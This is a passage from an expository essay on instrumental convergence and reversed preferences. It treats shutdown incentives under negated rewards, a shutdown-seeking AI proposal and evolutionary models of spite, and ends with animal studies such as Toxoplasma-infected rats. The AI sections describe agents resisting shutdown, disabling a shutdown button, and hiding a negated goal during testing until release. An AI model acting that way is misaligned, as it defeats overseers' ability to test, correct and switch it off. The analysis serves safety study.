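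He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what most agents choose. His proof uses two utility functions that happen to be negations of each other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

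| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three outcomes equally, dislikes one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Dislikes three outcomes equally, likes one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both agents want power, but they would choose different kinds. The first wants protection from the outcome it dislikes, and the second wants a better chance of the one it likes.

The disagreement disappears if an agent can get absolute power, which for Tarsney means being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. But he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is dangerous and means giving up a quiet life.

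### Pairing a goal with its negation

Neither theorem compares a goal with its negation, but we can work out a simple case. Suppose there are n possible outcomes. One is shutdown, and an agent that stays on can secure any one of the other n − 1. All strict rankings of the n outcomes are equally likely, and resisting shutdown carries no penalty. With four outcomes, the result depends on where U ranks shutdown.

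| Rank of shutdown under U | Agent with U | Agent with −U |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Shuts down | Stays on |
| 2nd | Stays on | Stays on |
| 3rd | Stays on | Stays on |
| 4th | Stays on | Shuts down |

Each row has a probability of 1/4, so both agents stay on half the time. In general, U ranks shutdown first with probability 1/n and last with probability 1/n, so the probability that both stay on is

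1 − 2/n

The chance that both agents avoid shutdown is 0 for two outcomes, 50% for four, 80% for ten and 98% for a hundred. The two agents never both shut down, because shutdown can't be both the best and the worst outcome for the same goal.

The calculation uses only rankings, so it doesn't matter that −U may not be a permutation of U. The result does depend on how we list the outcomes, as we would expect from Dreamland. Suppose that 50 of the 100 outcomes are different ways of shutting down and that all rankings are still equally likely. The probability that neither the best nor the worst outcome is a form of shutdown is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%. There is now also about a 25% chance that both agents shut down, each in a different way.

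We don't need these probabilities for a particular goal. The paperclip maximiser and minimiser both stay on because shutdown leads to neither the most paperclips nor the fewest.

### When negation changes a survivor into a shutdown-seeker

Some goals do put shutdown at one end of the scale. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 receives a reward of +1 for every step it stays on and nothing after it stops. Staying on for ever is worth

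1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Staying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent stays on. If we negate its rewards, staying on is worth −10 and stopping is still worth 0, so it shuts down as soon as it can.

This happens only because every step has the same sign. If the agent could choose at each step between an action worth +1 and one worth −1, negation would only change which action it chose, and both versions could earn 10 by staying on.

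It also matters whether the agent cares about the world or only about its own rewards. A paperclip minimiser that loses a point at every step for each paperclip in existence can stop losing points by shutting down, if scoring ends when it shuts down. A minimiser that cares about the paperclips themselves gains nothing by shutting down, because the paperclips will still be there.

Adding a constant to an agent's rewards can have the same effect as changing their sign. Suppose an agent gets −1 per step while it is on and zero after shutdown, so it prefers to stop. If we add 2 to the reward for each step before shutdown, the agent gets 1 per step and prefers to stay on. Its choice changes because we raised only the value of staying on, whereas adding a constant to a utility function raises the value of every outcome equally. If we also added 2 per step after shutdown, then over ten steps staying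 on would be worth 10 and stopping 20, so the agent would still stop.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment. They showed that multiplying its rewards by a positive number and adding a constant can change it from suicidal to "dogmatically self-preserving". The underlying idea, described in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is to treat death as a permanent state with zero reward. An agent whose rewards are all negative will then prefer death to living.

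The same problem has come up in imitation learning, where a system learns a task by copying an expert. In one common method, a second program called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the learner's reward rises with D. The reward can be −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both formulas encourage the learner to resemble the expert. But at D = 0.5, the first gives a reward of 0.69 per step and the second gives −0.69. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing forever at that level gives a total discounted reward of 6.9 under the first formula and −6.9 under the second.

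In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov and colleagues point out that methods of this kind implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. The positive formula therefore rewards the learner for surviving, which helps in tasks where the expert tries to keep going. The negative formula gives it a reason to finish quickly, which suits tasks with a penalty for each step. With the wrong formula, a learner may prolong a task it should finish or end one it should continue.

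They correct the bias by also learning a reward for the state after the task ends. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the drawback that programmers then have to treat a task of limited length as endless and add extra end states to it.

Goals about other means can also break the symmetry. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and another that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. An AI with the opposite of the first goal would want to use as many resources as it can, so the two would disagree about resources, which both should want according to the convergence thesis. Tarsney likewise allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power. An agent with the opposite value would be drawn to power for its own sake.

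### An AI that wants to shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose using the exception as a safety measure. They would give an AI the single final goal of shutting down, then make shutting down difficult. For example, its owners could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. The AI would stay on and do useful work because that would be its best way to reach the button. If it learned to hack, it would break into the safe and shut down instead of using that skill against people.

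They suggest training such an AI by giving it a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. They acknowledge that it might come to value pressing the button rather than the shutdown itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. They mention that systematically negative rewards, as in Martin and colleagues' work, might build the goal in more deeply.

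An AI with the opposite goal wants above all to avoid shutdown. Its owners could get the same work out of it by threatening to press the button instead of promising to. As long as people control the button, the two AIs might be hard to tell apart by their work. But once they learn to hack, the AI that wants to be shut down opens the safe to press the button, while the other disables the button.

The proposal has difficulties. An AI that wants to shut down might misbehave so that people switch it off, for instance by producing disturbing pictures when asked for cute animals. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding with a slow shutdown, which takes away most of the AI's computing power but does not quite stop it, so that misbehaving works less well than doing the task. They also consider an AI that fears its attempt to shut down will fail, and so tries to disempower humanity first. They think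 it would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutting down, because people might block a takeover.

### How much planning does this take?

Heylighen argues that the combinatorial explosion he found in chess rules out instrumental convergence too. A paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and so on without end. It would then have to plan for each and check how the plans affect each other. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust. He concludes that no agent could complete the calculation, however much computing power it had.

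This is a good objection to treating real agents as if they followed the optimal policies in Turner and colleagues' theorem. But an agent doesn't have to list every obstacle to see that it can do nothing once it is switched off. People can't calculate all the consequences of their actions either, but they still save money and lock their doors. Rough rules like these are useful because they serve many aims and protect against many dangers nobody has listed.

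Heylighen also thinks that the values a language model learns from human writing would restrain it. He expects a model told to maximise paperclip production to look for better machines and cheaper materials, not to suggest turning people into paperclips. He may well be right about an ordinary model. His account is still compatible with a milder kind of convergence, because human writers recommend raising money, making allies and keeping backups for almost any large project, including one to abolish paperclips.

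He adds that language models have no drive to survive and take their goals from users. But convergence doesn't require a drive to survive. A long task from a user may itself give a model a reason to avoid interruption, which is partly why researchers now test how models respond to shutdown.

### Short-sighted and patient agents

Foresight can keep an agent alive even if it regards its own death as good. Suppose it values dying at 5 and each year of work on its other aims at 1, with a discount factor of 0.9 per year. Dying now is worth 5. Working for a year and then dying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so it lives another year, and next year it will reason the same way. With a discount factor of 0.7, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5, so it dies at once. At the edge of the cliff, Street's creature either had no other aims or gave them no weight.

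Natural selection depends on reproduction as well as survival. A patient animal that wanted its young to die would also have to see some use in raising them. Otherwise, its values would disappear when it died, unless others had copied them.

Selection among AI systems may depend on how they behave in a test. Suppose a developer tests a group of agents, half with the developer's goal and half with its negation, and removes any that act against the developer's goal. An agent with the negated goal can act on it immediately, which is worth 1 to the agent and leads to its removal. Or it can behave well for ten rounds and act after the test, when it will have more freedom to achieve something worth 20.

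With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, waiting is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 20, or about 7, so the agent waits. With a factor of 0.7, waiting is worth about 0.6, so the agent acts at once and the developer removes it. The agent waits only if its factor is above about 0.74.

If half of the agents with the negated goal are patient enough to wait, the test favours the original goal by reducing the negated goal's share of the group from a half to a third. Repeating the test would remove none of the remaining agents with the negated goal, because they are all good planners who can wait ten rounds.

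The mouse that wanted to die needed false beliefs to behave like its neighbours, but these agents need only the true belief that acting too early would ruin their chance. Selection can't distinguish them from agents with the original goal as long as both behave the same way. Gradient training has a similar limit because its loss function scores outputs, so two models that give the same outputs get the same score.

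Bostrom describes an agent of this kind whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, and turn against them once it expected to produce more by destroying them. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their proposal does not solve this problem, because a dangerous AI could imitate a safe one during testing so that its developers release it.

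But the imitation may not be perfect. An agent with the negated goal has to recognise every situation in which acting on that goal would be a mistake, and this may take time or computing power that an agent with the original goal can use for the task. If this makes the agent with the negated goal even slightly worse at the task, selection for good performance can gradually remove it.

Developers can also make waiting less attractive. If the agent in the example expected the test to last 30 rounds, waiting would be worth 0.9³⁰ × 20, or about 0.85, so it would do better to act at once, and the developer would catch it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would still wait.

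## Models in which selection chooses the sign of a preference

An agent with an unpopular goal may benefit from hiding it until a test is over. A visible preference may also benefit its holder, because others adjust their behaviour to it. In some economists' models, this adjustment determines whether selection favours people who care about their partners or people who wish them ill.

These models use a method that the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, later called the indirect evolutionary approach. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys the work that followed. In older evolutionary game theory, each player inherits a strategy, such as always cooperating. In the indirect approach, players inherit preferences and do whatever best satisfies them, given what the others do. Selection then depends only on the resulting material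 payoffs, such as food or money, so a player who likes losing may satisfy that preference and leave no descendants.

### Goodwill and spite between two partners

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, used this approach to study altruism. Two players choose how much effort to make, x and y, and their material payoffs are

x(ky + m − x) and y(kx + m − y)

Here m is a positive number that sets how much effort yields on its own, and k, between −1 and 1, is the effect of each player's effort on the other. If k is positive, the efforts reinforce each other, as when two hunters drive the same herd. If k is negative, they offset each other, as when two people pick berries from the same bushes.

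Each player maximises their own payoff plus α times the other's. A selfish player has α = 0, a player with goodwill has a positive α, and a spiteful player has a negative one. If the partner's weight is β, the two players' best efforts are

x = [m + k(1 + α)y]/2 and y = [m + k(1 + β)x]/2

Suppose a player's α rises slightly, which changes x by a small amount dx. This affects the player's material payoff in two ways. The change in the player's own effort adds (ky + m − 2x)dx, which equals −αky dx by the equation for x. The partner sees the change in α and responds by changing y by k(1 + β)/2 × dx. Each unit of y is worth kx to the player, so the total change is

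[−αky + k²(1 + β)x/2] dx

At a stable value of α, no small change pays, so the bracket is zero. Everyone also has the same weight, so β = α and y = x. Dividing by kx gives α = k(1 + α)/2, and therefore

α = k/(2 − k)

Selection favours goodwill (α = 1/3) when k = 0.5 and spite (α = −1/5) when k = −0.5. When k = 0, neither player's effort affects the other, so α doesn't change what anyone does and selection doesn't act on it.

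Alger and Weibull report the same result in another form, with a weight of 1 − k/2 on one's own payoff and k/2 on the partner's. For k = 0.5 these are 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. (They also give α = k/2 as equivalent, which appears to be a slip.)

Bester and Güth did not allow negative weights, so they concluded that selfishness was stable when k was negative. Two later papers pointed out that spite would do better. Possajennikov finds in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that spite is stable for a large set of parameters. Alger and Weibull point out that such results depend on which preferences the modeller allows to compete.

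We can see how each trait spreads by setting m = 10 and working out the material payoffs.

| Player and partner | Goodwill (k = 0.5, α = 1/3) | Spite (k = −0.5, α = −1/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player, selfish partner | 44.44 | 16.00 |
| Player with the trait, selfish partner | 44.63 | 16.07 |
| Selfish player, partner with the trait | 46.49 | 15.58 |
| Both with the trait | 46.88 | 15.63 |

A lone player with goodwill in a selfish population earns 44.63, while the others earn 44.44, because the partner responds to the extra effort by working harder. Where efforts offset each other, a lone spiteful player also works harder, but the partner responds by working less and leaves more berries on the bushes. Both traits also persist once they are common, because a selfish newcomer earns less than the residents.

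Goodwill raises everyone's payoff from 44.44 to 46.88, while spite lowers it from 16.00 to 15.63. Selection favours spite here even though everyone would be better off without it.

Alger and Weibull show that, in a wide class of such games, the sign depends on whether efforts reinforce or offset each other, even if effort always benefits the other player. Two flatmates both benefit from a clean kitchen, but the more one cleans, the less the other needs to. A flatmate who visibly doesn't care about the other's comfort cleans less, and the other cleans more. Alger and Weibull suggest that natural selection could therefore sustain more altruism among people who lived by hunting big game together than among those who gathered scarce food, but they don't test this conjecture.

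Only the part of the preference that concerns the partner changes sign with the environment. Selection does not favour an exact negation in either environment, because a player with −U would not only reverse their attitude to the partner but also want to lower their own payoff. They could lower it without limit by working far too hard, so they would do terribly with either value of k.

### Managers and hawks

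Company owners can choose such preferences deliberately. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that did not behave roughly as profit maximisers were unlikely to stay in business for long. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd later showed that an owner may earn more by hiring a manager who wants something other than maximum profit.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 16 minus their total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns about 11.1. If one owner openly bases the manager's bonus two thirds on profit and one third on sales revenue, that manager produces more, the rival cuts back, and that owner's firm earns about 12.4. But the other owner has the same incentive, and if both use this bonus, each firm earns only 8.

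Visible preferences can also keep two types in the population at once. In the hawk-dove game, two players who both fight get −1 each, and two who both give way get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. When flexible selfish players meet each other, they fight two thirds of the time and earn 2/3 on average. But when they meet someone who they can see always fights, their best response is to give way.

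Rare fighters therefore do very well. As they become more common, they meet each other more often and their payoffs fall. Selection keeps both types because each does better when it is rare. According to a result Alger and Weibull describe, the population can settle at a stable mixture, which for these payoffs is ten fighters to every three flexible players.

### When nobody can see what you want

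All these results require other people to know a player's preferences, or at least to respond as if they did. If preferences are hidden and partners meet at random in a large population, a partner's effort can't depend on the player's α. The term for the partner's response then drops out of the calculation, and nothing makes up for the fitness a player loses through goodwill or spite.

In the population with goodwill, everyone makes an effort of 7.5 and earns 46.88. A selfish newcomer whose preference is hidden makes an effort of 6.875 and earns 47.27, so selfishness spreads, and average earnings eventually fall back to 44.44. In the spiteful population, such a newcomer earns 15.67 while the others earn 15.63, so selfishness spreads there too, but it raises everyone's earnings. Possajennikov likewise finds that only selfish preferences are stable under incomplete information.

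Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a more general result about games with a finite number of strategies. As Alger and Weibull describe it, any stable population with hidden preferences must behave as selfish players would in equilibrium. Its members may still have unselfish preferences, as long as these never lead them to act differently. Alger and Weibull studied a wider range of games and found that selfishness is stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour. Selfishness may not be stable in small populations, because each person's own type affects the mix of types they meet.

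Real preferences are partly visible. If people benefit from seeming generous, they may benefit even more from seeming generous while acting selfishly, which would make the appearance worthless as evidence. Some economists think blushing and uncontrollable anger reveal what people want because they are hard to fake. Some models give players an imperfect signal of each other's preferences, but Alger and Weibull note that economists know less about these cases than about those in which preferences are fully visible or fully hidden. People also choose their partners, and *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice (2023)* argues that the indirect approach is incomplete unless it lets preferences influence who meets whom.

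### Helping relatives

Hidden goodwill can survive if people who have it tend to meet each other, as relatives do. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) modelled selection on genes that affect how relatives treat each other. According to what biologists now call Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the act costs the actor, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same genes as the actor. Suppose a bird can give up one chick of its own to help a full sibling raise three more. With r = 1/2, rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, so genes for helping spread. For a half-sibling, r is 1/4 and rb is only 0.75, so they don't. Street's common judgement about kin fits the rule, though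 the rule also sets a limit on how much to help.

Alger and Weibull extend this reasoning to hidden preferences. Let σ be the chance that someone with a rare new preference has a partner who shares it. For full siblings, σ can be 1/2. Selection then favours players who give weight 1 − σ to their payoff given what their partner actually does, and weight σ to the payoff they would get if their partner did the same as they do. Alger and Weibull call such a player *Homo moralis*, because asking "what if everyone did this?" resembles Kant's test for a moral rule.

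In the effort game, this gives siblings payoffs of 48.0 when k = 0.5 and 16.5 when k = −0.5, both higher than selfish players earn. So siblings picking berries hold back for each other's sake, whereas selection favoured spite among strangers picking berries when they could see each other's preferences.

If siblings can also see each other's preferences, both effects operate. Alger and Weibull, in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, find more cooperation than Hamilton's rule, applied to actions, predicts when efforts reinforce each other, and less when they offset each other. In the effort game with σ = 1/2, kinship makes the stable α positive in both cases, but it is about 0.77 for k = 0.5 and about 0.23 for k = −0.5.

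Alger and Weibull modelled adult siblings who work separately and may share what they produce. They found that the stable degree of altruism was lower in harsh conditions, even though sharing is most valuable there. People work harder in such conditions, so a slightly less generous sibling who ends up with too little is still almost certain to get help.

### Hamilton's account of spite

Under Hamilton's rule, selection can also favour an animal that harms itself to harm another. If the victim loses offspring, b is negative, so rb is positive when r is negative too. Relatedness, r, is negative when the victim is less likely than average to share the actor's genes.

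Biologists use "spite" for an act that reduces the lifetime reproduction of both the actor and the victim. The spiteful players in the effort game earned more than selfish ones, so a biologist would call their behaviour selfish.

For an example of biological spite, suppose an insect gives up one offspring to make a rival lose three, and the four freed places go to the insect's relatives. The rival has a 10% chance of sharing the insect's version of a gene, and the relatives have a 50% chance. Patel, West and Biernaskie, in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, measure the rival's relatedness by comparing it with those who benefit:

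r = (0.1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.8

Then rb = −0.8 × −3 = 2.4, which exceeds the cost of 1. Counting copies of the gene directly gives the same result. The insect loses 1, the rival's loss removes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the relatives' gain adds 4 × 0.5 = 2, for a net increase of 0.7. The gene spreads because harming the rival helps the insect's relatives.

Hamilton also suggested that animals in a very small population might evolve to harm others indiscriminately. If we measure relatedness against the whole population, including the actor, everyone else's average relatedness to the actor is −1/(N − 1) in a population of N. This is −1/4 in a population of five and only −1/1000 in a population of 1,001.

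Patel and colleagues argue that such harm is really selfish. Suppose one of five animals gives up one offspring to make the others lose eight between them. If all five share the nine freed places equally, the actor gets 1.8 of them, a net gain of 0.8. In a population of 1,001, it would get back less than 0.01. They make the same argument about animals that defend a larger territory than they need. In the model, the owner's own offspring benefit from the reduced competition, although earlier biologists had called this behaviour spiteful.

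### Soldier wasps

The best-known candidate for true spite is the wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*. The female usually lays one male and one female egg in a moth's egg. Each wasp egg develops into many genetically identical larvae, which feed on the growing caterpillar. Some larvae become soldiers that never reproduce, and female soldiers kill many of their brothers. This leaves more food for the soldiers' genetically identical sisters.

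Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007) modelled this conflict in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps* and found that the soldiers' biology fits a role in reducing the number of males. Killing brothers can count as spite, since the soldier gives up reproduction and the brother dies. But Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that this label is partly a matter of choice, because the killing could equally be called altruism towards the sisters.

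The evidence that soldiers direct their attacks at less related larvae is mixed. In earlier experiments, soldiers attacked these larvae more, but stopped discriminating when the experimenters removed the membrane around the larvae. In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) put a single soldier with embryonic tissue of the other sex in each of 244 one-hour trials. Females attacked more often than males, as expected, but both sexes were more likely to attack closer relatives.

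Dunn and colleagues used the larger soldiers that appear late in development and mainly fight other species, so the result may not apply to the small early soldiers that mostly attack their own species. It still shows that the wasps' behaviour is less well established than it should be for a textbook example.

The model in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* predicts that killing about 94–98% of the males in a brood is best for the genes of both sexes, and field data agree well with this. A few males are enough to fertilise all the females, and every extra male uses up food. The dead males lose their chance to reproduce, but their surviving clone brothers pass on the same genes. On this account, the killing looks less like hostility than like a body shedding cells it doesn't need.

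### How common is spite?

*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* calls examples of evolutionary spite "extraordinarily rare". To show that a harmful act is spiteful, biologists have to rule out any later benefit to the animal that did it. Harming a stranger is also probably rarely the best way for an animal to help its family.

But spite may evolve under less restrictive conditions than Patel and colleagues think. In their model, it evolves only if animals can direct harm at less related individuals. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* describes a model in which individuals pay a cost to damage the environment for whoever lives there later, without recognising anyone. This behaviour can evolve even in local groups of 50. Relatives tend to live near each other in the model, so location may partly substitute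 for recognition.

Bacteria are a more promising place to look for spite than large animals. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* makes toxins that kill competitors but reduce the producer's own fitness. *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Gardner and colleagues, 2009) treats this as spite. In an experiment reported in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) varied whether bacteria competed mainly with their neighbours or with the whole population. Spiteful strains did better under local competition and when neighbours were moderately rather than closely related. Earlier work had shown that these conditions select against indiscriminate altruism.

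Spite may also occur between genes in the same animal. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* describes a gene variant that damages sperm that lack it, so 90% of a male's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. This works well if the female mates with only one male. But the variant also harms the sperm that carry it, and when a female mates with both a carrier and a normal male, the carrier's sperm fail to fertilise the egg about 87% of the time. In one wild population, the variant died out in less than a decade.

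## Reversed preferences in animals and human groups

In the effort game, changing the sign of k was enough to turn goodwill into spite. Equally small changes can reverse real preferences. Biologists have made worms avoid a smell they normally like and mice seek out a bitter taste, in each case by making one receptor in a different kind of cell. An animal's nervous system could therefore produce preferences other than the usual ones.

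### A smell, a taste and a memory

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and relies mainly on smell and taste to find its way. It crawls towards the chemical diacetyl, which it detects with the receptor protein ODR-10 in a pair of neurons, AWA. Another pair, AWB, detects a chemical that the worm avoids.

Troemel (1999), in *Chemosensory receptors in Caenorhabditis elegans*, describes an experiment, first published in 1997, in which she and her colleagues moved the receptor from one pair to the other. They took mutants that had no working ODR-10 and ignored low concentrations of diacetyl, and added a copy of the gene that was active in AWB. They put the worms in the middle of a square plate with diacetyl along one edge, and an hour later compared the numbers near the odour and far from it.

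| Neurons with ODR-10 | Response to diacetyl |
|---|---|
| AWA (the normal arrangement) | Approach |
| None | No response |
| AWB | Avoidance |
| AWA and AWB | No response |

Eight separately made strains with the receptor only in AWB all avoided diacetyl. Killing the AWB neurons with a laser eliminated the avoidance. The altered worms still approached most other attractive odours normally. Extra copies of the gene in its usual place did not make worms avoid diacetyl.

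The worms in the last row seem to receive two opposite signals that cancel out. AWA and AWB pass on the diacetyl signal through different channel proteins, so the researchers could block one signal at a time. The worms avoided diacetyl when AWA's channel was disabled, and regained some of their attraction to it when AWB's was disabled. An animal that appears indifferent may therefore have two opposite tendencies of similar strength.

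Troemel and her colleagues tested only one receptor in one new location. Also, a neuron doesn't always produce the same response. Rockefeller University's *By recognizing odors, a single neuron controls reactions* describes later work in which a single sensory neuron could change a worm's preference. Some alcohols normally attract the worm but repel it when certain other attractive odours are already present, because the same pair of neurons then responds in the opposite way.

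Mice have some tongue cells that detect sweet substances and others that detect bitter ones, which are often poisonous. When researchers engineered mice to make a bitter receptor in their sweet cells, the mice became strongly attracted to the bitter substances that activate it. Mice with the same receptor in their bitter cells avoided those substances. Whether a mouse seeks or avoids a substance therefore depends on the connections of the cell that detects it, while the receptor determines only which substances the cell can detect.

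Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, reversed a learned preference. They engineered mice so that neurons active during a chosen experience would make a light-sensitive protein. The researchers could later reactivate those neurons by shining blue light into the brain. The experience was four electric shocks to the feet for some mice and two hours with a female for others.

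Two days later, the mice explored a box in which the light came on whenever they entered one end. Mice with labelled shock memories avoided that end, while those with labelled memories of a female spent more time there. The researchers then switched on the shock neurons in the first group while those mice spent 12 minutes with two females. After another two days, the light attracted these mice instead of repelling them. The reverse procedure made the other group avoid the light that had attracted them.

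Mice without the light-sensitive protein did not switch, and neither did mice that received the light without the new experience. But the effect was modest: the published test statistics imply that group differences accounted for about 13% of the variation in the final test when fear became attraction, and about 8% when attraction became fear. Mice given the fear-to-reward treatment also froze less in the original shock chamber, although they had not been back there since the shocks. This is better evidence that the memory itself had changed.

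The switch worked with neurons in the hippocampus, which records where an experience happened, but not with neurons in the amygdala. Redondo and colleagues conclude that each amygdala cell is wired to drive either fear or reward. If so, the memory of a place can switch between fear and reward by connecting to different amygdala cells, without any change in what those cells drive.

None of these experiments shows why animals have the preferences they usually have. Natural selection is a likely explanation for the worm's preferences. Many odours that attract it come from the bacteria it eats, so a worm that avoided them would probably go hungry. One could test this by keeping ordinary and altered worms together on food that smells of diacetyl and counting their descendants, but Troemel and her colleagues measured only where the worms went. Experience is the immediate explanation for the mouse's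 memory, though selection presumably gave mice their dislike of injury and their interest in mates. The experiments also don't show what the animals felt, and their feelings might in principle have been reversed too.

### Rats that approach cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in members of the cat family. Cats catch it by eating infected prey and spread it in their faeces. An infection that made a rat approach cats could therefore help the parasite while harming the rat.

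Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (2000), in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*, tested this with four odours, one in each corner of an outdoor pen. Webster (2025) recalls in *Who makes the decisions?* that the corners smelled of the rat itself, fresh wood chips and water, cat urine, and rabbit urine. The researchers moved the odours between tests and filmed the rats at night. The people who scored the 670 hours of video didn't know which rats were infected. Uninfected rats strongly avoided the cat corner, but infected rats did not, and some were attracted to it.

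This is about as close as a wild animal comes to Street's cliff-runner, but the rat's other preferences seem to stay the same. Webster reports that infected rats had the same social rank and mating success as uninfected rats, and responded the same way to the smell of rabbits, dogs, mink and foxes.

Other laboratories have found the same attraction. *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents* (Vyas, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports it in rats. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) found that infection changed activity in brain areas that rats need for their normal defence against cats, and increased activity in areas involved in sexual attraction.

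Some of the later support is weaker. In *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors*, infected rats averaged 37 for time near cat urine, 26 for dog urine and 23 for water. The cat and dog averages differ by about 11, which is less than the reported spread of about 17 around each, so this result gives little evidence about whether the attraction is specific to cats.

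The most serious challenge comes from a study of mice. *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues, 2020) found that mice infected with *Toxoplasma gondii* were less anxious and more curious in general. They investigated an experimenter's hand that uninfected mice avoided, and they spent more time near an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice. Infected mice were attracted to bobcat urine when it was the only odour available. But when they could choose between several odours, they spent more time than uninfected mice with the smells of fox and guinea pig, and showed no particular interest in bobcat.

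Mice with more parasite cysts in their brains behaved more abnormally, and strains of the parasite that produced few cysts had little effect. Boillat and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to inflammation of the brain. But their results may not apply to rats, which do not become visibly ill from the infection as mice do. The Scientist's *The Ultimate Game of Cat and Mouse* describes a study in which rodents stayed unafraid after researchers could no longer find the parasite in them. Early inflammation could still explain this if it left lasting damage.

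A sick animal may also be easier to catch, whether or not this helps the parasite. Webster cites a finding that sea otters with moderate to severe brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma* were 3.7 times more likely than uninfected otters to be attacked by sharks. Since the parasite can't reproduce sexually in a shark, the increased risk is probably a side effect of the infection.

### Does the parasite benefit?

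Nobody has shown in a controlled experiment that infected rats are more likely to be eaten, because letting cats hunt them would be unethical. Worth, Lymbery and Thompson (2013), in *Adaptive host manipulation by Toxoplasma gondii*, argue that the usual explanation "requires a rethink", partly because the changes in behaviour may not bring the parasite to more cats.

Field studies offer indirect evidence. *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals* reports that 7 of 63 water voles killed by cats in Switzerland were infected, compared with none of 48 caught in traps. If infection made no difference to whether a vole was caught by a cat or a trap, there would be about a 1.6% chance that cats had caught all seven infected voles. However, voles that live near cats may be more likely to catch the parasite and more likely to be eaten.

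A study of wild hyenas, *Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids*, links infection to risky behaviour around members of the cat family. *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore* reports more risk-taking in another wild species. These studies have the advantage of observing animals that face real dangers. But researchers did not assign infection at random, so bold individuals may simply have been more likely to become infected.

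If the parasite does benefit, it is because selection acts on its genes separately from the rat's. *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association* (Vyas, 2015) describes the rat's behaviour as an "extended" phenotype, an effect of the parasite's genes outside the parasite's own body. Predation by cats would tend to eliminate a rat gene for approaching them, but it could spread a parasite gene with the same effect.

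But the parasite doesn't depend entirely on cats. Webster found it in 35% of the rats in a colony that had been isolated from cats for about three years, a rate similar to that in wild rats. She thinks mothers mainly passed it to their young. Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, also say that it can persist indefinitely without reproducing sexually, by passing from mothers to their young and from infected prey to the animals that eat them. A parasite that spreads from mother to young needs its host to live long enough to breed, so making rats approach cats has a disadvantage for the parasite too.

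To see how the two routes compete, suppose one strain makes rats approach cats, another doesn't, and each has infected 100 rats. Every rat that escapes the cats passes the infection to one of its young.

| | Ordinary strain | Strain that attracts rats to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Rats eaten by cats | 20 | 30 |
| Rats that escape and breed | 80 | 70 |
| New infections if each eaten rat leads to 5 | 180 | 220 |
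| New infections if each eaten rat leads to 0.5 | 90 | 85 |

The second strain spreads faster if an eaten rat leads to more than one new infection, and more slowly if it leads to fewer. Either way, selection on the rats favours resistance, because only 70 of the rats with the second strain breed, instead of 80.

That selection may be fairly weak. If 35% of rats have the second strain and the others survive as well as rats with the ordinary strain, the average rat leaves only about 4% fewer offspring than a resistant one. Resistance would not spread if it reduced reproduction by more than that, for example by using up energy.

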